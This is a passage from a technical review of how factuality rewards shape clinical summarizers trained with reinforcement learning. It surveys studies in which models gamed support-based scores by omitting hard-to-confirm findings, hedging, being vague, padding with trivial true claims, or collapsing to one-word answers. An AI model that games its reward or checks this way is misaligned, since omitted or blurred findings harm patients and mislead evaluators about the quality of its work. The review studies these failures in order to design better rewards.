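| Smoothed share, S/(N + 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.89 | p > S/(N + 1) |
| Number supported, S | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 | p > 0 |
| Minus the number of errors | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Whole summary supported (1) or not (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never |
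| Number supported, minus 3 per error | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | p > 0.75 |

Summary C scores highest or ties for highest in every row, even though it omits the nodule. None of the six scores depends on what a claim is about.

The share of supported claims is undefined for an empty summary because it divides by zero, so the developer has to choose a value. If that value is 1, an empty summary gets full marks. If it is 0, one safe sentence is enough to get them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid the division by zero by adding 1 to the number of claims, which also makes it easier for an added claim to raise a short summary's expected score. B's smoothed score is 0.8, and adding the nodule with a 95% chance of support would raise its expected score to about 0.83. The effect fades with length. A summary with 30 supported claims and no errors would gain only from a claim with a chance of support above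 97%.

Counting supported claims reverses the incentive and encourages the model to write at length and to guess, because any claim with some chance of passing is worth adding and mistakes are not penalized. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues moderate this by adding a small multiple of log(1 + S) to some versions of their reward, so that each further claim adds less than the one before. Counting errors instead favors saying less, because an empty summary makes no errors and gets the best possible score.

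Some researchers have scored the whole text at once. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier that reads a news article and its summary and estimates the probability that the article establishes everything in the summary. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer to a general question 1 if a model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An empty answer contradicts nothing, so it would get 1. This is partly intentional for questions that a model cannot answer, because "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer. That reason applies much less to a clinical summarizer, which has the record as its input.

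If claims pass or fail independently, the chance that the whole summary passes is the product of their individual chances. If each claim has a 99% chance, a summary of four claims has a 96% chance of passing and one of thirty has a 74% chance. Adding a claim with a 95% chance cuts the whole summary's chance by a twentieth, whatever its length. If the score is instead the share of claims that are supported, the same claim lowers the expected score less in a longer summary. An all-or-nothing score should therefore discourage long summaries more than the share does, until they contain an error. After that, the score is 0 and further errors don't lower it.

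All-or-nothing scoring has an advantage, though, because a model cannot make up for an error by adding easy claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that this makes the score harder to exploit than the share of claims supported.

With a fixed penalty per error, the developer decides how much a mistake counts. If each supported claim earns 1 point and each error loses k points, adding a claim raises the expected score when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold does not rise as the summary improves, so a perfect summary can still gain from a claim that is probably right. In the table, k is 3 and A and B tie. A smaller penalty would put A ahead, as her family doctor would want. Of the scores in the table, this seems the most sensible for clinical use because it makes the trade-off between errors and missing facts explicit. But it doesn't limit length, and it still gives the nodule no more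 credit than her lack of fever.

### What limits the pressure

Training does not usually follow the inclusion rule to its end, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most methods maximize the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The ideal solution has a simple form. For any two summaries, it multiplies the starting model's odds between them by

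e^((difference in reward)/β)

Summary B scores 0.125 more than Summary A. With β at 0.1, full training would multiply the odds of B over A by about 3.5, so a model that initially strongly preferred summaries like A would still write many of them. With β at 0.01, it would multiply the odds by roughly 270,000. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, but the strength of the penalty still matters. Both Roit and colleagues and Chen, Asai and colleagues saw their models write shorter text when they weakened it.

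The penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, including its omissions. If that model's summaries seldom included incidental nodules, staying close to it would not help this patient.

An instruction to write a summary of a certain length can prevent summaries like B, but not summaries like C. If the model always makes eight claims, its expected score is the average of their probabilities of being confirmed, which is highest when it picks the eight facts that are easiest to confirm. The nodule is included only if it is one of those eight out of the ten facts on her list.

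The rule can also lead to a longer summary that still leaves out what the reader needs. Whenever the score is below 100%, adding a supported claim raises it, however obvious the claim is. Summary A could add ten statements such as "The patient is an adult" and improve from 0.875 to 17/18, or 0.94, while keeping its error about vomiting. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that such padding also raises the usual precision scores for biographies. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times earns perfect precision, and models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements can exceed 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that training on their smoothed share alone increased the number of supported claims, some of them less relevant to the question.

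Jiang and colleagues propose filtering the claims before checking them. Their method looks for a set in which no claim implies another, and favors claims that are hard to guess from obvious statements such as "this is a person". In a clinical summary, this would remove most of the credit for padding. It would do little to prevent the omission of the nodule, because a fact can be hard to guess without being important, like the name of the patient's dog. Once padding earns little credit, deleting doubtful claims becomes a more attractive way to raise the score. A model could also keep a doubtful finding but word it so vaguely that the checker has little to reject.

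## How hedged, vague and unmentioned findings are scored

A model can make a finding useless to the next doctor without writing anything false, by hedging it, describing it vaguely or leaving it out. The table shows an example of each for the kidney stone patient's lung nodule, which her radiologist reported as a definite finding. The verdicts are predictions of how a checker would score each version if it accepts any claim the source establishes.

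| Wording in the summary | Likely verdict | What her family doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Specific: "CT showed a 7 mm nodule at the base of the left lung, which needs a repeat scan in six months." | Supported | Which scan to order, and when |
| Hedged: "CT may show a small lung nodule, and follow-up could be considered." | Supported | That there is possibly a nodule, with no clear need to act |
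| Vague: "CT showed incidental findings." | Supported | Nothing to act on |
| Silent: no sentence about the nodule | None | Nothing |

The hedged sentence passes because if a scan shows a nodule, it is also true that there may be one. The word "may" implies a doubt the radiologist did not have, but none of VeriFact's three labels fits a claim that is true and too weak. The vague sentence also passes because it is true of this patient, as it is of many others. If the summary leaves the nodule out, the checker has no claim to judge.

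Under the inclusion rule, adding the specific nodule sentence slightly lowers Summary B's expected score, while adding a vague sentence that is certain to pass leaves it unchanged. Being vague about the nodule therefore scores the same as omitting it, and both score higher than the more useful specific sentence. If the prompt requires a sentence about every scan result, the vague sentence is the highest-scoring option. This assumes that the checker marks vague claims as true. Some checkers may not, since Mujahid and colleagues found that broad sentences about stories and legal judgments tended to score lower.

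### Copied hedges and added hedges

Whether a hedge is faithful depends on the source. If the radiologist had written that a 7 mm spot "may represent a nodule or scarring", the summary should keep the "may" so the family doctor knows that someone still has to find out what the spot is. But this patient's radiologist reported a definite finding, so the same words would misreport it.

Language models often make the opposite mistake and turn a possibility into a firm diagnosis. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 documents from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in the documents and sorted them into five levels of certainty: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear") and mentioned only as something to check ("rule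 out"). Three language models then condensed each document into a handoff summary for clinicians and rewrote it in plain language for patients. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five phrases into definite statements. Telling them to preserve hedges did not fully solve the problem.

Some of those apparent changes may be labeling errors, because two reviewers who checked a sample of the program's phrases judged only 82% correct. None of the five levels covers findings that are definitely present, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model adds a hedge to them.

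*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models raise or lower certainty when they rewrite text. Five models paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half the sentences contained a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". Another model compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of the original. Between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases differed in certainty, depending on the model. Across these and similar tasks with scientific findings, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause. Repeated rewriting made the problem worse, which is a concern in hospitals, where one summary often draws on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical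 sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

The models in these studies tended to overstate before any training on a support score. Neither team did such training, so the results do not show whether it leads models to hedge. A checker that accounts for certainty would reject "pneumonia" where the notes record "possible pneumonia", and training against it could correct the tendency to overstate. But the same checker would probably accept "possible pneumonia" where the notes record "pneumonia", so a model could pass by hedging everything.

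Penalizing changes in certainty in either direction would remove this loophole, and the comparison that Belem and colleagues used could supply the penalty. Their judge compares the two texts without being told which is the original, rates which sounds more certain on a five-point scale, and repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The resulting reward would be noisy, though, because even people agree only weakly on such ratings. The human raters' agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

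### Do factuality scores favor vague claims?

The most direct evidence that trivial statements can raise precision scores comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained models to write uninformative biographies. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a precision of 54.0% with ordinary biographies and 83.0% with uninformative ones. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after the same training. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in a set of biographies and then added trivial sentences. With enough trivial sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

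Uninformative answers gained much less on health and medical questions, scoring 83.6% compared with 83.4% for ordinary answers. Being vague raises the score very little when most specific claims already pass. Clinical summaries are probably closer to this case, since the model is given the patient's record. The incentive to be vague is likely to be strongest for the few findings that are hard to confirm.

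These models learned to be vague from examples, so the experiment shows that the score tolerates vagueness but not that a model would become vague during training without such examples. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this can happen in general question answering, where training a model for factual accuracy often led it to avoid errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative.

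### A verifier that favored vague diagnoses

The same problem appeared in a medical setting when Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model to diagnose diseases from descriptions of tissue samples. The model read a case and listed up to ten possible diagnoses, with the likeliest first. A larger language model, the verifier, decided whether any of them matched the true diagnosis. If the match was in position i of a list of n diagnoses, the reward was

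e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ controls how much the position matters. The formula favors short lists with the right answer near the top. A list with one entry earns the maximum of 1 if the verifier accepts it, so a single diagnosis broad enough to match almost any disease would be ideal. Hua and colleagues found that their verifier did favor vague diagnoses that matched many diseases.

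To catch vague diagnoses, the verifier also receives a list of related diseases from each original case report, which doctors had considered but which were wrong. A proposed diagnosis that fits most of them is too vague to count. "Malignant tumor", for example, would fit every disease on a list of cancers. The model gets no credit for a vague diagnosis and loses 0.3 points. The same penalty applies to diagnoses that contradict the facts, such as testicular cancer in a patient with ovarian cancer.

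It is unclear how well the penalty works. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of related diseases, and Hua and colleagues never trained a model without the penalty for comparison. The trained model could still be vague. In one test case, a woman's eyelid tumor was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells lining blood vessels. The model's first list had ten entries, including "metastatic tumor" and seven types of metastatic tumor, but not Kaposi sarcoma.

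The idea could also work for summaries, although Hua and colleagues tested it only on diagnosis. A developer could check each sentence against the patient's record and against altered copies in which the scan shows a different finding, such as a liver cyst or an enlarged lymph node. "CT showed incidental findings" would pass against every copy. The specific sentence about the nodule would pass only against the real record, which is a sign that it is informative.

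### Scoring specificity

Another approach gives a specific claim more credit than a vague one. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, score each claim in a draft answer after deciding whether to keep it, make it less specific or delete it. A supported claim scores 1 point in its original form, 0.6 in its less specific form and 0 if deleted. An unsupported claim kept in either form loses 1 point.

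If the specific nodule sentence has a 95% chance of support, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. A vague version that is certain to pass scores 0.6, and leaving the nodule out scores 0. The specific sentence has the highest expected score as long as its chance of support is above 80%. A family doctor would want the specific sentence ranked first, the vague one second and omission last, but the support score gives the opposite order for Summary B.

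The score has two weaknesses as a reward for summaries. It gives every less specific version of a claim 0.6 points, so "incidental findings" earns as much as "a small lung nodule that needs follow-up", which is still useful. It also averages over only the claims in an existing draft, so omitting a finding does not lower the score, and Summary C would get full marks. Huang and colleagues designed the method for editing finished drafts, where it brought a modest benefit. On 11,705 claims from answers to general questions, the average score rose from 0.846 for the unedited drafts to 0.902 when the system could only delete doubtful claims, and to 0.913 when it could also make them less specific.

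Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the degree of vagueness in a claim by estimating how far it narrows down the people or things it could describe. "Born in London" fits a smaller share of people than "born in England", so it carries more information. By this measure, "CT showed incidental findings" would score very low, because it fits a large share of patients who have had a scan. But a claim can be specific without mattering to anyone's care. For example, the exact minute the patient arrived would probably score higher than the nodule.

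A developer could instead ask a judge which of two answers is more informative. The question-answering researchers tried this during training. Their judge compared each answer with one from the original model and was told to ignore accuracy, but the number of claims barely increased. They suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones despite that instruction.

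### Findings left off a checklist

When a summary does not mention a finding, the reader has to decide what the omission means. If a chest X-ray report does not mention fluid around the lungs, the radiologist may have looked and found none, or may not have commented on it. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this ambiguity can affect training. Its model reads images and does not summarize notes, so the results apply to clinical summaries only by analogy, but the model's fixed list of 12 findings makes omissions easy to count.

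The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fills in the checklist from one chest X-ray, marking each finding present or absent and adding a short note. It can leave findings out, although it is prompted to include all 12. A separate checking model receives the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), but not the image. It determines whether the checklist supports the sentence. The checklist scores 1 if this verdict matches a label extracted from the report, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares 16 checklists for the same image.

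The researchers paired X-rays whose labels agreed on every finding except the one in the sentence, so that the sentence was right for one image and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the image cannot tell the two cases apart. They measured discrimination as the share of right sentences accepted plus the share of wrong sentences rejected, minus 1. The result is 0 for a checklist that ignores the image and 1 for a perfect one.

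During training, a program marked every missing finding as absent before the checking model saw the checklist. Omitting a finding therefore earned about the same score as marking it absent, and took less writing.

| Training | Findings listed before, out of 12 | Findings listed after |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, run 1 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Main model, run 2 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Main model, run 3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
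| Second model, one run | 2.2 | 1 |
| Main model with a charge for omissions, three runs | 10.4 | 12 in every run |

The first three runs differed only in their random seeds. In run 1, the trained model listed a single finding on 30% of its checklists, while in run 3 it listed nearly everything. A reward that neither penalizes nor encourages omissions evidently does not always produce them, and the outcome depends partly on chance.

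The most extreme case is in the study's supplement, where the researchers trained a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the same method in a single run. After training, it listed exactly one finding per checklist, the one it marked present. It had listed only 2.2 before training, and its discrimination showed no detectable improvement.

The main model learned to read the images better. On 273 pairs from patients it had not seen, average discrimination rose by 12.6 percentage points as scored by a simple rule that compared the checklist mark with the sentence, and by 11.8 points as scored by MedGemma, a medical model not used in training. However, the researchers could not rule out that MedGemma also rejected noticeably more correct sentences.

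Omissions probably contributed to such rejections. When the checking model used in training read the checklists as written, without the added absences, it rejected more correct sentences after every run than before training. The increase was 21.1 points for run 1, which had the shortest checklists, 10.5 for run 2 and 4.2 for run 3. Three runs are too few to establish the pattern, but individual verdicts fit it. One checklist listed a widened area in the middle of the chest as the only visible abnormality. Two checking models rejected "No pleural effusions" because the checklist did not mention them, but both accepted the sentence once the program had entered effusion as absent.

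Checking models disagree widely about findings that the checklist does not mention. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight models correct negative statements about such findings. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1.0% of these statements, the checking model used in training 64.0%, MedGemma 79.0% and Phi-4-mini 97.0%. Acceptance was also a poor guide to whether a statement was correct. The model used in training accepted 65.8% of the incorrect negative statements, slightly more than of the correct ones. An instruction to treat unlisted findings as absent changed that model's behavior somewhat but had no clear effect on several of the others.

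Measuring a summary's recall involves the same kind of judgment. For example, Summary A does not mention that the kidney stone patient had no fever. A checker like Phi-4-mini might count that fact as conveyed, and one like Gemma-3-4B would not, so two developers could report quite different recall for the same summary. The nodule is less ambiguous, because the eight models accepted only 4% to 18% of correct statements that an unlisted finding was present. For clinical use, it is safer to treat silence about a finding as conveying nothing, as radiologists do.

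Vosoughi and colleagues then repeated the three runs with a penalty for omissions. They subtracted 0.25 times the share of the 12 findings that a checklist left out, so a checklist with one finding lost about 0.23 points. This was enough to make the model list all 12 findings on every checklist in the validation set, but it did not make the added statements accurate. Discrimination did not detectably improve over the runs without the penalty. In one run, the model marked a finding present on 46.3% of the images for which the report correctly denied it, compared with 28.2% in the matching run without the penalty. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest giving separate credit for correct statements that a finding is present and correct statements that it is absent.

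## What training for faithfulness does to completeness

If the inclusion rule holds, training on a support-only score should make a model drop the facts that are hardest to confirm. A direct test would train a clinical summarizer on precision alone and have clinicians count the critical findings that no longer appear in its summaries. Six studies that trained models provide less direct evidence, because they measured length, the number of correct facts, or how relevant readers found the text. Their results conflict. Some models wrote much less after training, while others included more correct facts.

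None of the six counted lost critical findings, and the measures they used instead can hide losses like the nodule missing from Summary C.

### Training on corrected summaries

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, came closest to a direct test. They trained models to write discharge instructions with fewer hallucinations. The model first drafts the instructions from the brief hospital course. A detector marks text that the hospital course does not support, and the model revises the draft. Detection and revision repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revised version to the original, so that its first drafts contain fewer errors.

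The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and notes from a public hospital database. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each text counted 29 hallucinations before training and 15 after. Their average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90.

The relevance rating should have fallen if training had removed a lot of important information. But the clinicians did not list what was missing, and removing clutter can also make a text more relevant. The revision prompt included instructions to check for missing symptoms, procedures, medications and key test results, and to add anything clinically important that the draft lacked, so the preferred text in each pair could be more complete as well as more accurate.

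The clinicians' ratings of the other versions suggest that this instruction produced the gain in relevance. MedCAT is a program that matches medical terms in the two texts, and the MedAlign detector is a language model with guidelines for marking errors.

| Version | Hallucinations | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 3.23 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 4.13 |
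| Revision with the MedAlign detector | 22 | 3.95 |
| DPO on summaries revised with MedCAT | 15 | 3.90 |

Revision without a detector raised relevance the most, though hallucinations increased slightly. Among the four versions that used the revision prompt, those with fewer hallucinations also had lower relevance. Removing unsupported statements may have also removed some useful content, but the differences are small and a relevance rating is not enough to confirm this.

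Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7 after DPO, but statements that contradicted the hospital course stayed at 8. Revision with MedCAT had cut those contradictions to 1. The model seems to have learned to leave out doubtful additions without learning to correct its misreadings. The training is meant to remove invented content, but it would be harmful if the model also began to omit true findings that are hard to confirm.

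The experiment could not detect every important omission because its source was itself a summary. If the doctor who wrote the hospital course had left out a lung nodule, neither the detector nor the clinicians could have detected the omission.

Training the model to imitate instructions written by clinicians raised hallucinations to 57 and lowered relevance to 3.03. One likely reason is that clinicians include information from outside the hospital course, so a model that imitates them learns to add details it has no source for.

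### Deleting unsupported claims

*uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits a language model's draft summary instead of training a summarizer. The system uses a classifier to remove claims that the source does not support, then looks for important source sentences that the summary does not cover and inserts them. Nagar and colleagues added this last step because removing claims can also remove important information. If the step fails to find that information, the summary can remain incomplete.

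In one of their examples, a chest X-ray report described a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on the right. It also noted that a feeding tube had slipped back so that its side opening lay in the esophagus, and that someone should advance it. The draft summary included neither finding. It covered four points:

- a heart catheter had moved and was probably coiled in the right side of the heart
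- staff had received advice to repeat the scan
- there was no pneumothorax
- part of the left lung had collapsed

The classifier rejected everything except the collapsed lung, which left a three-word summary, "Left basilar atelectasis". The third step, which compares key sentences from the source with key phrases from the summary, should have found the gaps. But it could not extract any key phrases from such a short text, and it reported that nothing was missing.

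The final summary has perfect precision and is nearly useless. Deletion removed a dangerous false statement about the pneumothorax, and the tube was already missing from the draft. But the three-word version would get a far higher support score than the draft, and that score would not reward the model for adding the tube or the pneumothorax.

Nagar and colleagues chose this case to show a failure, and their average results were better. With GPT-4 and their best prompting method, the two editing steps raised scores on QuestEval, an automatic estimate of how much information a summary retains from its source. Scores rose from 0.35 to 0.39 for radiology reports, from 0.43 to 0.45 for medical conversations, and from 0.38 to 0.40 for patients' questions. An automatic measure of support rose for the reports and conversations but fell slightly for the questions. Two surgeons also compared the edited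 radiology summaries with those from an earlier method. Where a summary had invented or missing information, they preferred the edited version in 46% of cases and the earlier method in 8%. These results are for deletion and addition together, so they do not show the effect of deletion alone.

Their comparison of prompting methods also suggests that support and completeness do not always conflict. Chain of Density, which has the model pack more information into its summary, raised QuestEval scores for all three kinds of text with Llama 3 8B. The measure of support fell slightly for radiology reports (0.83 to 0.80) and sharply for patients' questions (0.90 to 0.69), but rose for conversations (0.27 to 0.71).

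### A reward that halved the length of radiology reports

The largest loss of medical content came from a reward that includes recall. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained RadVLM to write the findings section of a report from a chest X-ray. They ran GRPO separately with four rewards, each comparing the generated report with the radiologist's. These rewards work similarly to those used for summarization, although writing a report from an image is a different task.

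| Reward | Average length in characters | Agreement on 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 207 | 49.0 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 |
| GLEU | 209 | 56.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 |

The last column is an F1 score for how well the two reports agree on 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart. GLEU compares wording, BERTScore compares meaning, and RadCliQ combines several measures. RadGraph F1 extracts medical terms and the relations between them from both reports, then calculates precision and recall.

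With RadGraph F1 as the reward, the reports became less than half as long, and their agreement score with the radiologists' reports fell by a third. Gundersen and colleagues see this as a strong sign of reward hacking. They did not count omissions, and false findings can also lower F1, but reports that lost this much text and agreement almost certainly lost findings too.

Omitting something the radiologist mentioned lowers recall, but a gain in precision can offset this in the F1 score. Suppose the radiologist's report contains 20 items. A generated report with 20 items, 8 of them correct, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.4 each. A report with only 5 items, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Its F1 is also 0.4, although it contains three fewer correct items.

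Adding an item raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, which in this example means above 20%. That condition is much easier to meet than the one for precision, so training on F1 should usually discourage very short reports. But Gundersen and colleagues trained on a strict version of the score, in which the relations between terms must match as well as the terms. Stock phrases about normal lungs will often match, but a correctly described unusual finding may not if the radiologist worded it differently. This could explain the short reports, but nobody has tested the explanation.

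Even on RadGraph F1, the model did worse than the models trained with the other three rewards. It scored 20.1 on the more lenient version that Gundersen and colleagues used for testing, up from 19.0 before GRPO, while the others scored between 23.9 and 25.8.

A shorter report is not always less complete. Training for RadCliQ also shortened the reports by about a sixth, but it made them agree more closely with the radiologists' reports. Some of the lost text was probably wrong or unnecessary.

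Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) warn in *REVA-PO* that a model could exploit RadGraph F1 by repeating keywords. In their example, the radiologist's report describes a normal chest. A readable and accurate report scores 0.500 against it, while a string of words beginning "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750. The example shows a weakness in the score, but they do not say that a trained model wrote the string.

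When Guo and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as a reward, recall on 14 findings rose slightly, from 0.431 to 0.440. It reached 0.455 with BLEU-4, which rewards runs of up to four words that also appear in the radiologist's report. The same kind of reward led to a collapse in the other project. One difference is that Guo and colleagues' method regularly returns the model to the version that has scored best across several measures on separate validation data. A version that wrote very short reports would probably do badly on some of those measures, so training would not continue from it.

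### Shorter news summaries and one-word biographies

Roit and colleagues' 2023 news experiment comes closest to testing a reward based only on whether the source supports the summary. The reward did not depend on whether the summary covered the important points. They trained models from the T5 family, which is now old, to summarize BBC articles in one sentence.

With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, training raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 63.9% to 94.7% and reduced the average summary length from 21.7 to 17.7 words. With a stronger penalty, the classifier accepted 83.2% and the average length fell only to 20.1 words. People accepted fewer summaries than the classifier did, judging 56.6% of those from the weak-penalty model to be fully supported, up from 27.3% before training.

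Although the summaries became shorter, raters said that 78.0% of them captured the important information, up from 61.6% before the faithfulness training. The starting model's training data probably explains much of this improvement. That model had learned from the opening sentences of BBC articles, and the rest of the article supports only about a fifth of those sentences. It had therefore learned to invent details, and removing them left more room for important information.

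But the summaries also became less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the newer summary had lost a detail. One still reported two arrests but no longer mentioned the suspicion of manslaughter. In 13, the newer summary had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". The articles probably did not support many of the lost details, and Roit and colleagues do not say how many were true. A model that avoids errors by being less specific could also drop true details, which in a clinical summary might include the size of a nodule or the date of the next scan.

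The smallest of the three models behaved very differently from the others, raising its reward by writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones. It had 220 million parameters, compared with 11 billion for the largest.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported an even more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for making answers more factual. One of them, FAITH, uses questions with short correct answers. Its reward model accepts a response if the correct answer contains it, so it can accept a single word.

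Before training, the model's biographies averaged 27.6 checkable claims, 12.0 of them supported. After training with FAITH, they averaged 0.6 checkable claims, 0.4 of them supported. Precision rose from 0.351 to 0.374, the highest of any method, although the biographies had lost most of their information.

On another set of questions, most of the trained model's answers contained no checkable claims. Amatya and colleagues scored those answers as 0, which gave the model an average precision of 0.101. Leaving them out would raise the average to 0.781. The original model scored 0.618, so whether the trained model looks much worse or much better than the original depends on how a developer scores answers with no checkable claims.

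FAITH's collapse shows that precision can improve while an answer loses nearly everything a reader would want. The collapse is not direct evidence about support scores, because FAITH's reward does not check each claim against a source.

### More facts, but less relevant ones

Chen and colleagues found the opposite of the predicted effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer general questions with different combinations of reward terms. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers it generated for each question. The table gives averages over six test sets.

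| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on the most precise answers removed a quarter of the supported claims, as the inclusion rule would suggest. GRPO with a precision reward then more than made up for this loss. Compared with the original model, precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, supported claims increased from 23.5 to 30.0, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1.

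This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues also say that training on a factuality reward alone made their model write much shorter answers. As Amatya and colleagues point out, Chen and colleagues' smoothed share favors the longer of two answers with the same precision. But at 70% precision, going from 40 claims to 50 raises the share only from 0.683 to 0.686, so the formula alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

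A better explanation may be that the model found true statements that were easy to make. The judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, even though the new ones were more accurate and had more correct facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said only that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, and adding one for relevance largely fixed it.

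A clinical summarizer could pad its summaries in the same way, with normal test results and routine care.

Amatya and colleagues repeated this training with a tenth as many steps and did not see the increase in detail. Precision for biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. For another set of questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. These results suggest that the increase in detail needs longer training or a different setup, though a shorter run does not refute the original result.

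Answers with more true but irrelevant claims also earned a higher average reward. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. However, these claims were about as common with the other methods that gave long answers, so the reward may have failed to penalize them without causing them.

Another of the five methods, FLAME, ranks answers to factual questions by plain precision, S/N, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the more precise ones. This is closer to a test of the basic support score. Compared with the original model, supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 for biographies and from 19.9 to 18.2 for the other questions. This loss of detail was modest, but precision did not improve significantly on either set. The loss may have come from an earlier fine-tuning stage, because DPO itself changed the results very little.

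### Why the results differ

The six studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them reveals little about causes. Comparisons within a study are more useful because most of the setup stays the same.

The form of the reward matters. Gundersen and colleagues started each run from the same model with the same settings, but reports averaged 209 characters with GLEU and 93 with RadGraph F1. They used a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model in all four runs. This may have allowed the collapse, but it cannot be the whole cause, since the other three rewards did not produce one.

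Matching the lengths of paired answers also helps. When Chen and colleagues tried DPO as an alternative to GRPO, the more accurate answer in a pair tended to be shorter because it had fewer false statements. DPO could therefore teach the model to prefer short answers regardless of accuracy. To prevent this, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The resulting model gave 25.7 supported claims per answer, up from the original model's 23.5, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so controlling length evidently did not keep the content useful.

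A model that rarely makes unsupported claims can improve its score only a little by saying less. Roit and colleagues used the same method on BBC articles and Reddit posts. The classifier accepted 63.9% of the starting model's BBC summaries, and training made them 18% shorter. It accepted 94.1% of the Reddit summaries, which became only 4% shorter.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods and found that the later training stage changed precision on long answers by less than three percentage points. They suggest that the earlier stage had already set the length and format. A developer who fine-tunes a summarizer on short examples may therefore get short summaries regardless of the reward used afterward.

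Prompts can counteract some of the pressure by asking for specific content. The request for missing information probably accounts for much of the higher relevance that Seethakantha and colleagues found. In Guo and colleagues' radiology project, one stage of fine-tuning added a separate image classifier's list of likely findings to the prompt. Recall rose from 0.353 to 0.431 in that stage, a much larger gain than any of their rewards produced later. The stage also trained more of the model's parameters, but Guo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the list.

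Current clinical summarizers are probably more like the Reddit model than the BBC one, because most of their claims are already supported. Training them on a support score may therefore shorten their summaries only slightly, but even a small average reduction could be serious for some patients. A 4% cut to a 25-sentence discharge summary removes one sentence, which could be the one about the nodule.

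## Adding recall to the reward

A reward can penalize omissions if it checks the summary against a list of facts it should convey. Several projects have combined precision with recall in this way. This removes most of the incentive to write less, but a summary can still score well while omitting the most important finding.

### How recall changes the inclusion rule

A reward based only on recall would favor saying everything, so developers combine it with precision, usually as F1. The general form is F-beta, in which β sets how much recall counts:

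Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

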